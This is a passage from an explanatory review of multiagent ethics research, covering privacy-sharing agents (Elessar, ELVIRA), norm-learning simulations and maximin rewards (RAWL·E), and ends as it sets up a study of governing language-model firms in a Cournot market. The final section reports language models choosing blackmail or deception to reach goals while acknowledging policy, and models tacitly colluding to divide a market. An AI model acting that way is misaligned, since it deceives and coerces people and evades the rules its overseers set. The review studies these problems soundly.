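where S\* and R\* are the lowest values of S and R among the options, and S⁻ and R⁻ are the highest. The number k, between 0 and 1, determines how much the total loss counts relative to the largest single loss. A low Q is good.

The agent chooses the option with the lowest Q if that Q is lower than the runner-up's by at least a threshold h, or if the option also has the lowest S and the lowest R. Otherwise, the agent may choose any option whose Q is within h of the lowest. The threshold is meant to reflect the user's attitude to risk.

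### Times Square in numbers

Ajmeri and colleagues compare three options for the meeting with Harold: sharing with everyone, with common friends, or only with Grace. Frank weights pleasure and recognition at 2 and his other values at 1. Harold weights privacy at 4 and his other values at 1. The table shows the losses on the four values for which the options differ, with k = 0.5.

| Option | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
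|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

For example, Harold's privacy has a utility of 0 if Gimli tells everyone and 1.5 if it tells only Grace. His loss from the public post is therefore 4 × (1.5 − 0) / (1.5 − 0) = 4. Telling only Grace has a Q of 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.17, the lowest of the options.

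Telling only Grace has the lowest R but not the lowest S, so Gimli has to choose it only if it beats the public post by at least the threshold h. Its lead is 0.33, so if h is larger, Gimli may pick either option. Ajmeri and colleagues give no value for h in the example. The usual threshold in VIKOR is 1 divided by one less than the number of options, which is 0.5 here and would allow Gimli to post publicly.

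### Changing the inputs

The choice is fairly robust to k. Telling only Grace has a Q of k/3 and posting publicly has a Q of 1 − k, so telling only Grace remains the best choice until k reaches 0.75. Above that, total loss has enough weight that Gimli posts publicly.

Harold's privacy weight matters more. The table keeps k at 0.5 and changes only this weight.

| Harold's privacy weight | Q for everyone | Q for common friends | Q for only Grace | Lowest Q |
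|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Everyone |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | Only Grace |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 | Only Grace |

The public post ties with telling only Grace for any weight above 2 and up to 3. At a weight of 2.5, a small error in measuring how much Harold cares would make no difference, but Gimli would have no reason to prefer the option that protects him, and the selection rule allows it to pick either. Other designers would involve the user at this point. *Taking Situation-Based Privacy Decisions* (Kökciyan and Yolum, 2022) proposes a privacy assistant that works with its user and, according to a University of Edinburgh article on the work, leaves ambiguous decisions to the person. In Times Square, asking only Frank would favour Frank, so Gimli would need to ask Harold too.

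The result also depends on the assumption that telling common friends harms Harold's privacy as much as telling the whole world. The example gives both options a privacy utility of 0, even though Harold prohibited only public sharing. If telling common friends reduced his privacy utility by half as much as a public post, that option would have an S of 4 and an R of 2. No other option would have a better S or R, so Gimli would tell common friends.

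Even an option that nobody wants can affect the choice. If the designer removes common friends from the original list, S becomes 4 for the public post and 5 for telling only Grace, while R stays at 4 and 2. The public post now has the lower S and telling only Grace has the lower R, so they tie at k = 0.5. The same tie occurs whenever there are only two options and one has the lower total loss while the other has the lower largest loss. Q shares this weakness with the mean of people's rankings, because both score each option relative to the others on the list.

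The formula also discards how large the differences in utility are. Suppose telling only Grace improved Harold's privacy by 0.1 instead of 1.5. His loss from the public post would still be the full 4, because the loss depends only on where an option falls between the worst and the best. Gimli would treat a trivial intrusion like a serious one unless somebody lowered the weight to match.

### The simulated societies

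To get realistic preferences for a larger test, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed the 58 students. They first asked how comfortable the students were with sharing personal information and whether sharing it had caused them trouble, and used the answers to classify each student as cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. The students then chose a sharing policy for various companions and eight places, including a graduation ceremony, an airport, a night hike, a hurricane and a bar visited with a fake ID. They chose twice, and before the second round the researchers told them which values each choice would promote or damage.

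The simulated society had 580 agents, ten for each student. They moved at random between the eight places for 2,000 steps, met one another, and decided what to share. The researchers ran each setting three times and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. One used only the phone owner's preferences, one chose the most restrictive policy, and one chose the policy most common among the people present.

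| Strategy | Average score | Lowest score in an interaction | Highest score in an interaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 3.071 | 0.279 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 3.075 | 0.241 |
| Owner only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 3.013 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 3.069 | 0.218 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the highest and lowest scores people accumulate over a period. Elessar's main advantage was in the lowest score. Its average score was only about 2% higher than that of majority voting, the next best.

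The worst-off person fared worst under the most restrictive policy, probably because some people badly want others to know where they are, for example during a hurricane. This result is a warning against treating secrecy as the safe default.

The researchers also built three societies, whose members were mostly cautious, mostly conscientious or mostly casual. Elessar had the highest minimum score in all three. It also had the highest average in the cautious and conscientious societies, but majority voting was slightly ahead in the casual one (1.387 against 1.383). Few people in the casual society mind being seen, and protecting those who do leaves the others slightly worse off.

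These differences were statistically significant and large relative to the variation within each simulation, but that is weak evidence that they hold for people in general. Running more steps can shrink the p-value, but the data still come from only 58 students. Simulating ten copies of a cautious student adds no information about cautious people beyond what one copy provides. Including societies with different mixtures of attitudes helps only partly, because they are also built from these students' answers.

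The agents also had an easier task than a real Gimli would. They knew everyone's preferences, and they were scored with the same kind of utilities they used to make decisions. A real agent would have to infer how Harold feels, and Harold could exaggerate how much weight he gives privacy to get his way. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents could exploit ethical ones and suggest that sanctions or something like guilt might help.

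The simulation can show only how the strategies compare when the information is good. In that case, the results show fairly clearly that considering everyone present can spare people the worst outcomes without lowering the average much, if at all. The simulation lacks an obvious comparison, an agent that simply picks the option with the best score for the worst-off person. With the same information, such an agent could not leave the worst-off person with a lower score than Elessar would in any given interaction.

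### Whether the procedure is Rawlsian

Ajmeri and colleagues present Elessar as an application of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that economic inequalities are unjust unless they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. They reason that fairness requires improving the worst-off person's experience, and that minimising R does this. They also point to the improvement in the lowest scores.

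But R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest loss to a person. The difference matters in the paper's Times Square example. In the simulation, a person's welfare is the weighted sum of their utilities. Applying that measure to the example gives the following scores.

| Option | Frank's welfare | Harold's welfare | Worst-off person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
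| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Only Grace | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

A maximin rule would rule out telling only Grace, because that leaves Frank with 0.5, lower than anyone's score under the other options. The other two options would tie, and Frank's higher score would break the tie in favour of the public post. Elessar instead recommends the option with the highest total welfare, as a utilitarian would. Frank loses something on pleasure, recognition and security, but R includes only the largest of these losses and doesn't account for the fact that they all fall on him.

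Few people would think Gimli should expose Harold. Harold asked Frank not to, and Frank loses only some enjoyment and attention. These are good reasons, but they concern Harold's prohibition and the kind of harm involved, not who is worst off.

Elessar also departs from maximin in that R measures how far an option falls short of the best one available for a value, not how well off anyone ends up. Decision theorists call minimising the largest such shortfall "minimax regret". The formula also combines R with the total loss, so the largest loss alone determines the choice only when k is 0. At k = 0.5, half the weight goes to the total loss, whereas Rawls developed his theory largely as an alternative to maximising totals.

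A further objection is that Rawls's theory was about a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy, and how they affect people's prospects over a lifetime. He measured those prospects by primary goods, which are things people need whatever their aims. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's later defence of the difference principle starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Nothing in Times Square corresponds to that starting point. However, *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, an early review of Rawls's book, found it unclear whether he was offering an ultimate standard for actions as well as for social arrangements.

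Rawls's argument for his principles depends on an unusual situation in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In *Minimizing Maximin*, Hubin describes the strategy Rawls gives them as selecting the act whose worst possible outcome is better than that of any other act. Rawls does not consider this strategy rational in general, according to lecture notes from Pomona College. One of his reasons for using it here is that utilitarian rules could leave some people with unacceptably little liberty or wealth. Revealing someone's location can occasionally be that serious, for example if he is hiding from a stalker, but most decisions about sharing are not.

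The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975). Suppose someone in New York can choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job however small that risk is. The example doesn't directly affect Elessar, which assumes that the agent knows what each option will lead to. Elessar also needs maximin only as a standard of fair distribution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that this standard is very different from maximin as a rule for taking risks, and gave reasons for it that do not depend on that rule.

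The best reply for Ajmeri and colleagues is to judge the rule instead of the single act. If hundreds of people's agents all use Elessar, the procedure is part of the system's specification and works much like an institution. Frank may lose in Times Square and win at the airport, so the procedure should be judged by how each person fares over time. The fairness score comes close to this idea because it uses accumulated experience, but it measures the gap between people, not the position of the worst-off. A defender could add that Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, and that R similarly stops many small pleasures from outweighing the one thing a person cares about most.

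This reply supports describing Elessar as inspired by Rawls, but it doesn't make the procedure maximin. A designer who wants maximin can easily get closer to it by adding up each person's utilities before looking for the lowest score. The Times Square example suggests that this designer should also decide which norms an agent may not trade away, because otherwise Gimli might expose Harold for the sake of fairness.

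### Explaining the choice to the people involved

Whichever formula Gimli uses, Frank will want to know why his post went only to his mother, and Elessar does not explain this to him. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) presents an agent that recommends who should see a photograph of several people and explains its recommendation to each person in the photograph.

Each person in the photograph has an agent. The possible audiences are the ones each person prefers plus a compromise between them. Each agent calculates its user's utility for every possible audience. Utility rises if the audience includes someone the user wants to reach and falls if it leaves that person out, with close contacts counting for more. Unwanted viewers raise or lower utility, depending on whether the user would rather share too widely or too narrowly.

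Each agent also scores the audience on four groups of values from Schwartz's theory. Choosing the most private option promotes conservation, accepting someone else's preferred audience promotes concern for others, getting one's own way promotes self-enhancement, and agreeing on an audience that nobody proposed promotes openness to change. The user's top-ranked group is worth 4 points, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The agent adds a group's points if the audience promotes it and subtracts them if the audience damages it.

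The agent multiplies the utility by the value score, and the uploader's agent adds up the results for everyone. It then checks whether another audience would score higher, whether another with the same score would promote more important values, and whether anyone would reject the leading audience. It recommends an audience for which none of these is true.

Multiplying utility by the value score can give misleading results. In the 2021 version, an audience with a utility of −3 and a value score of −2 gets +6, even though it is bad in both respects. The longer version, *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), corrects this by making the result negative. However, if the utility is −3, raising the value score from 2 to 4 still lowers the result from −6 to −12, so serving someone's values better counts against the audience. Adding the two numbers on a common scale would avoid this,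 though the designer would have to decide how much weight to give each.

ELVIRA also differs ethically from Elessar because it adds up everyone's scores and has no counterpart to R. Large gains for two people can therefore outweigh a serious loss for a third. Its question about rejection offers little protection, because the agents assume that people will accept whichever audience has the highest combined score.

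In Mosca and Such's example, Kay wants to share a photograph widely, Dan prefers a smaller audience and Zoe prefers the smallest. ELVIRA recommends Zoe's choice. It tells Kay what the others wanted and explains that her choice could harm them, would not make them happy and would not protect everyone's privacy. Because the recommendation matches Zoe's choice, ELVIRA tells her only the advantages, which are that she gets her way and everyone's privacy is protected.

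Mosca and Such first tested ELVIRA's recommendations on parts of Facebook's network containing 769, 1,446 and 4,039 people. They generated 500 conflicts in each, with three people per conflict and random preferences. They compared ELVIRA with an agent that maximised only utility, one that maximised only values, and Facebook's practice of letting the uploader decide. ELVIRA came second on both utility and values. It scored 0.4 standard deviations below the utility agent on utility, but well above it on values. It scored 0.59 below the values agent on values, but well above it on utility. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent designed to pursue both, so the simulation mainly confirms that the design works as intended.

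The user study is more informative. Mosca and Such analysed the answers of 233 people recruited online, after excluding the 27% who failed an attention check. Each person imagined being in six photographs, chose an audience for each, and then received a recommendation from one of the four systems for resolving a conflict with two simulated people. Participants said they were more likely to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of the utility agent or the uploader, but the differences were small (0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations). The differences were somewhat larger (0.32 and 0.34) when participants judged whether the other people would accept. ELVIRA and the values agent did not differ significantly.

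The 2022 article reports similar results from a larger study of 335 people. The advantages in personal acceptance were 0.18 over the utility agent and 0.25 over the uploader.

People were much more satisfied with ELVIRA's output than with the other systems' output. Only ELVIRA had a positive average on every question about whether the output was clear, detailed and useful. But the other systems gave a recommendation without ELVIRA's reasons, and several questions were about how well people understood the tool, so a system that explained its recommendations was likely to score higher. Because no group received ELVIRA's recommendations without the reasons, the study can't separate the effect of a better recommendation from the effect of a better explanation. Giving the utility agent an equally full explanation would have helped to separate them.

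A separate experiment in the 2022 article tested the effect of the explanation alone. Each of 64 people saw three conflicts, with the same recommendation presented in three ways: without reasons, with its advantages, or with a comparison to the person's own choice. People were more satisfied with either kind of explanation than with none, and neither kind was clearly better overall. They tended to prefer the list of advantages when they had got what they wanted and the comparison when they hadn't, though the second preference fell just short of statistical significance. Because of these preferences, ELVIRA gives Kay and Zoe different explanations.

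Users can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding the recommendation. ELVIRA's explanation comes from a template that always says the chosen audience satisfies everyone's preferences as far as possible. This loosely describes a sum of products, and it would sound just as reassuring if the result were wrong. A stricter test would be whether Kay can predict ELVIRA's next recommendation, or spot one based on a wrong belief about Dan. The explanation also tells Kay which audience Dan and Zoe each wanted, which some people would rather keep private.

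Participants' reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation suggest what else an explanation should cover. In almost 2,000 written answers, they most often mentioned what the photograph showed and what might happen if people saw it, followed by privacy and then other people's wishes. ELVIRA's only information about the content comes from the audiences people choose and whether they would rather share too much or too little, so it can't tell Kay that a picture might embarrass Dan at work.

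Elessar's losses could give a more specific explanation than ELVIRA's template does. Gimli could tell Frank that Harold would have lost 4 points on privacy from a public post, while Frank lost no more than 2 on any one value from telling only Grace. Frank could then object that his losses add up to 5, which is the objection to R in this example. Harold could reply that he had asked not to appear in public.

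## Agents that learn norms from one another

So far, someone has written Harold's prohibition and given it to Gimli. People also follow many norms that nobody wrote, such as standing on one side of an escalator, because they copy others and notice who gets scowled at. Software agents can learn norms this way too. *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (Tzeng, 2023) gives practical reasons for letting them. Imposing norms through a central authority takes substantial resources, and agents that can adapt need less human help when norms or circumstances change.

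### How a norm emerges

An agent repeats actions that have brought rewards and drops those that have brought penalties. Some of these rewards and penalties come from the environment, and others come from other agents' approval or punishment. As more agents settle on one action, other actions usually become less rewarding, so the remaining agents tend to adopt it too.

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, describe a system called Cha in which this process turns an option into a duty. When a driverless car foresees a conflict at a junction, it stores the rule "may go", along with one score for going and another for waiting. After each encounter, it updates the score of the action it took:

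new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.2 and both scores start at 0. If going costs 10 points whenever the other car also goes, two near-collisions lower the score for going to −2 and then −3.6. If waiting costs 1 point, two waits lower its score only to −0.36. The car comes to prefer waiting, and "may go" hardens into "must not go". Cars pass their experience on to newcomers with the same goals, so the norm can outlast the cars that first learned it.

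A norm that prevents collisions can still be unfair. If traffic is heavy in the direction that has priority, a car on the other road could wait indefinitely. Cha therefore gives agents a counterpart of guilt, equal to

β × max(other's cost − own cost − c, 0),

where β is how prone the agent is to guilt and c is how much inequality it tolerates. Suppose a car that has waited 5 seconds meets one that has waited 40. With β at 0.5 and c at 10, the first car takes 12.5 points off its score for going. Once such penalties have made going score lower than waiting, it gives way. Mashayekhi and colleagues report that Cha can improve both total gains and fairness in simulation, on the assumption that agents know each other's costs.

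Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged when 90% of agents behave the same way in the same circumstances. This conventional threshold measures uniformity, but it doesn't establish that the agents expect anything of one another. For example, nine in ten people may carry umbrellas in the rain, but nobody can hold the tenth to account for not carrying one. The threshold also doesn't show how the remaining 10% fare or whether the behaviour does any good.

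### Emotions, messages and hints

Agents can enforce a norm with signals milder than punishment. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), in *Noe*, simulated 400 agents that need food from a shop serving eight at a time, and can either queue or push in. Each agent loses one point of health per step and dies at zero. In one society, agents learn only from past rewards and punishments. In the Noe society, witnesses also show anger or approval, and offenders feel shame. Noe agents consider the likely results of pushing in, and the emotions around them amplify those results.

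| Society | Queueing norm kept | Deaths | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always queues | Always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Pushes in when it cannot get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

These are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps. Noe agents learned to queue within about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for the society with sanctions alone. The sanctions-only society followed the norm four times as often as the society without enforcement, but twice as many of its members died. Tzeng and colleagues explain that agents that learned early to queue starved while others kept pushing in. A norm that only some agents have learned can therefore be worse than no norm. The survivors then had short waits and good health, so the society's averages on those two measures look better than they should.

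The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of emotion, because Noe agents also considered consequences that the other agents ignored. The Noe agents ended up doing about as well as agents programmed to queue.

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compares several responses to an infected agent in a public place. A sanction forces the agent into quarantine, a "tell" warns it that quarantine may follow, and a hint, such as coldness, leaves it to infer disapproval. Agents treat tells and hints as possible sanctions, giving a tell 50% of the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30%. The system that uses hints is called Nest.

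Each simulated society had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 runs. They set the overall communication rate at 38% in every society that used communication. One society used only sanctions, while the others replaced almost half of them with softer signals.

| Society | Infected agents staying at home | Vaccinated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
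| No communication | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Sanctions only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Sanctions and emotions | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Sanctions and messages | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Sanctions and hints (Nest) | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Four of the societies passed the 90% threshold for isolation, but in three of them between a fifth and almost a third of the agents died. Nest also had far more vaccinated agents, although no norm required vaccination. Elsewhere, agents may have learned to avoid the clinic because of enforcement, since the clinic counted as a public place and agents mistook a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time. That would fit the high vaccination rate in the society without communication, but wouldn't explain why the problem didn't arise with hints.

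The results don't show that softer signals are better in general. A hint in Nest was both an immediate emotional reward or penalty and a warning about the future, whereas a message was only a warning. Both simulations also assume that signals are honest and that agents read them correctly, but outside a simulation, someone may act coldly for an unrelated reason, such as a headache.

The main norm in both experiments was also written in advance. The agents learned to queue or isolate, but they didn't invent the expectation that they should. The experiments therefore test enforcement better than they test how norms get their content.

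### Giving reasons for a breach

An agent that breaks a norm can try to justify itself. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Bella, who comes to the office without a mask because the risk of infection is low and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions the low risk and keeps her skin condition private.

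Their system, Exanna, automates this. The agent learns rules such as "with a colleague and no risk, wear no mask". When it acts, it gathers the rules behind its choice, removes any private fact unrelated to its own values or the observer's, and gives the observer the remaining facts as its reason. The observer adds these facts to its beliefs and works out what it would have done. If it would have done the same, it accepts the reason; otherwise it rejects the reason and sanctions the agent. The agent loses 1 point when a family member rejects its reason, but only 0.25 when a stranger does.

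The researchers ran ten simulations of 30,000 steps, each with 200 agents, half of which valued only freedom and half only health. They compared Exanna with agents that shared everything they knew and agents that shared their decision rules in full. Observers accepted 60% of Exanna's reasons and 58% of the others'. The average payoff, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70 for Exanna, 0.62 for agents sharing full rules and 0.59 for agents sharing everything. The article reports identical effect sizes for acceptance and payoff, which is probably an error, so it is safer to rely on the averages.

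Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none. This difference follows from the design, but sharing less did not make observers reject more reasons. Exanna agents' higher payoff may come partly from compliance as well as from better explanations. For example, only Exanna agents developed the norm that an agent that prefers not to wear a mask wears one with a colleague at the office.

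Acceptance in Exanna means only that the observer would have acted the same way. If both agents value freedom, the acting agent leaves the risk of infection out of its reasons, and the observer may accept them even though a third person in the room could fall ill. Singh and Singh set a higher standard by asking whether a reason is true, sincere and socially justified. Exanna also assumes that agents know each other's values, but Bella may not know what a stranger values.

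### What is common and what is right

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) object that agents derive an "ought" from an "is" when they learn ethics from other agents' behaviour or preferences. If a society routinely lets its weakest members go hungry, a newcomer that copies the majority will learn to do so too. Stable enforcement of a norm doesn't answer this objection, because even pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply, according to *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020).

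One argument for learning norms from others is that customs often reflect knowledge that a designer lacks. An agent that joins a queue because everyone else does will usually be right, even without a theory of why queues are fair. It also needs to know what people expect to avoid offending them. Common behaviour is good evidence of those expectations, but deciding whether they are justified takes further argument.

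Woodgate and colleagues propose giving agents a principle from moral philosophy to follow while they learn. They chose maximin and named the system RAWL·E after John Rawls.

### RAWL·E step by step

RAWL·E agents live on a grid where they gather berries, eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being is the number of days it has left to live:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / health lost per day.

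With the printed loss of 0.01 per day, each berry is worth ten days. An agent needs at least 0.6 health to throw one.

Suppose agent A has 0.7 health and two berries, which gives it 90 days, and agent D has 0.4 health and no berries, which gives it 40. A throws D a berry. The table ignores the health agents lose over time.

| | A | B | C | D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days left before the throw | 90 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
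| Days left after the throw | 80 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

The ethics module compares the lowest well-being among the agents before and after the action. Here it has risen from 40 to 50, so the module adds 0.4 to A's reward. It would have added nothing if A had thrown the berry to B, and it would have subtracted 0.4 if the action had lowered the minimum. The size of the change makes no difference. RAWL·E compares the agents' overall well-being, whereas Elessar identifies the largest loss on a single value.

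A also receives 0.5 from the environment for throwing a berry, so its total reward is 0.9. Eating the berry would have earned 0.8 and left everyone's well-being unchanged, because a berry counts the same whether it is carried or eaten. The extra 0.4 therefore gives A a higher immediate reward for helping D than for eating, although agents also learn to consider later rewards. An agent without the ethics module gets 0.5 for throwing and 1.0 for eating.

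The published descriptions of the penalty are inconsistent. In the algorithm, an agent loses 0.4 when the minimum falls. In the account of the experiment, it loses 0.4 when it could have raised the minimum but chose not to. Under the second rule, A would earn only 0.4 for eating while D went hungry, so it would have a much stronger incentive to share.

An interaction module feeds the total reward to a neural network, which learns what actions bring reward over time. The norms module then records the agent's behaviour as a condition and an action, such as throwing a berry when its own health is high and a neighbour's well-being is low. It scores each behaviour by multiplying how often the agent has used it by its reward, and reduces the score as the behaviour ages. It periodically deletes the lowest-scoring behaviours if its store is too full. Once 90% of the agents share a behaviour, it enters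 the society's common list of norms.

### The two harvests

Woodgate and colleagues tested societies of four agents with 12 berries, each for 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents can reach only berries in trees and short agents only berries on the ground. In the allotment harvest, each agent can gather only from its own plot, and some plots produce more than others. The baseline agents used the same kind of neural network without the ethics module.

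| Average result | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

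The worst-off agent's well-being was 32% higher with RAWL·E in the first harvest and 51% higher in the second, and total well-being was no lower. RAWL·E agents also used norms of throwing berries more often. But the amount the worst-fed agent ate did not differ significantly. Well-being includes berries an agent is carrying, so sharing raises the score before anyone eats. The gain in survival was statistically significant in both harvests but tiny, at less than one step in the allotments.

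The RAWL·E agents also differed from the baseline agents in more than the ethics module. To avoid giving them extra rewards overall, the researchers reduced their reward for eating or finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 and halved their penalty for failed attempts to eat or throw. These changes make selfish actions less attractive and throwing less risky, so they may account for some of the improvement. A baseline with the same rewards and penalties but no ethics module would have separated the effects.

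The reported settings also can't all be right. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step cannot starve in 50 steps, yet episodes ended early because agents died. The code is public, so researchers can check which values the simulation used.

In a follow-up, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) gave agents different principles in a new harvest scenario where each could collect berries of only one colour. In preliminary results from 1,000 episodes, the worst-off agent accumulated an average of 2.06 berries in a society of egoists, 2.09 under maximin, 2.81 under a combination of principles and 3.23 under egalitarianism. Rewarding agents for raising the minimum, as maximin does, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will raise it. Maximin may give agents too little feedback because it responds only to the lowest score,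 while the egalitarian formula responds to everyone's distance from the average.

### Who chooses the principle

Woodgate and colleagues are right that a principle such as maximin can give grounds for rejecting a common practice, which a headcount can't. But the designer still has to justify the principle. The facts can show how to help the worst-off, but they don't establish that agents ought to, and moral philosophers disagree about that, as Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge. The same technique could also instil a bad principle. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) notes that the preferences in moral principles can range from entirely pro-social to entirely anti-social.

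The designer also chooses the size of the rewards. If the ethics module added 0.2 instead of 0.4, agent A would earn 0.7 for throwing the berry to D and 0.8 for eating it. The agents might then learn a different norm, even though the designer could describe the principle as maximin in both cases. A group that wants its agents to learn norms should therefore have a say in these rewards, as it should in a written specification.

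When everything is added into one reward, a large enough gain for A can also outweigh harm to D. Woodgate and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest combining rewards with explicit prevention of unethical outcomes. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) instead treats each norm as a separate objective, allows some norms to take priority over others, and offers formal guarantees on minimising violations. This method requires somebody to supply the norms, so agents lose some of the independence from designers that made learning attractive.

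### Whether agents can see who is worst off

RAWL·E agents observe everyone's well-being exactly. Suppose instead that A believes D has 60 days left when D really has 40. C now appears to be the worst-off, with 55, so A throws the berry to C. By A's estimate, the minimum rises from 55 to 60, and the ethics module adds 0.4. But D still has 40 days, so A has learned to help the wrong agent.

Relying on agents' own reports would bring back the problem of exaggeration, since B could claim to have 30 days left and receive the berry that D needs. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave it to future work to infer well-being from what an agent can observe locally.

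Mashayekhi and colleagues defend a similar assumption in Cha by pointing out that people can judge each other's situations well enough to be considerate. Rough knowledge would often be enough for RAWL·E too, because it depends only on whether the minimum rises or falls. In the example, A would still help D unless it overestimated D's well-being by more than 15 days.

But hunger is easier to judge than how Harold feels about a photograph. If Gimli had to monitor Harold's well-being continuously to protect his privacy, the monitoring would itself intrude on it. Harold would reveal much less about himself by objecting, and his objection could be enough for Gimli to infer that posting the photograph would leave Harold worse off.

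## Language-model agents under rules and sanctions

Elessar agents need norms and preferences in a form a program can calculate with, and RAWL·E agents learn from numerical rewards. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, so an agent built on one can work from Harold's own words. If he writes "please don't let people online know where we are", the agent can infer that a photograph of Frank in front of the Times Square billboards would break the request, even if nobody tags the location. It can also argue about whether a norm applies and respond to objections its designer didn't anticipate.

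An agent can understand a norm and still break it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which leading models chose blackmail or deception to reach a goal, even while acknowledging that they were violating policy. Another paper from the same group with the same main title (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training a model on people's ratings can make its wrong answers more persuasive. A language-model Gimli that ignored Harold's request might therefore give an excuse that Harold would struggle to tell from a good reason.

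### A market with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a written rule or a system of sanctions does more to stop language models from colluding. They used a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and total supply determines the price. They took their version from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which language models divided a market among themselves without anyone telling them to.

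Two firms each make products A and B, up to 100 units in total per round. In Lin and colleagues' version, the price of a product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

A language model runs each firm. Every round, it receives the firm's costs, up to 30 rounds of market history and its own notes from earlier rounds, and it chooses quantities to maximise long-run profit. The firms can't message each other, but each sees what the other has produced, so they can settle into a pattern in which each leaves one product to the other.

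The benchmark for competition is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. The table uses the prices and costs above to compare this equilibrium with two ways of dividing the market.

| | Competition | Each firm makes only its cheaper product | Each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the cheaper product per firm | 46.7 | 60 | 80 |
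| Units of the other product per firm | 26.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70.00 | $57.50 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 | $1,438 |

The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two firms sell equal amounts and 1 when one firm sells everything. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. They compared each measure with its value under competition and combined the results into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). When each firm makes only its cheaper product, concentration is 86% higher than under competition, which is above the 80% threshold for severe.

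The market ran under three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the constitutional condition, each model's instructions included a notice prohibiting coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply to raise prices. The notice warned that the firms might be monitored, but there were no penalties. This "constitution" was only text in the instructions, unlike the principles Anthropic used to train a model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The institutional condition added monitoring and fines.

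The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some markets one model ran both firms, and in the rest two different models competed, giving six combinations. The researchers ran each combination 15 times under each condition, or 90 runs per condition.

### One violation from detection to good standing

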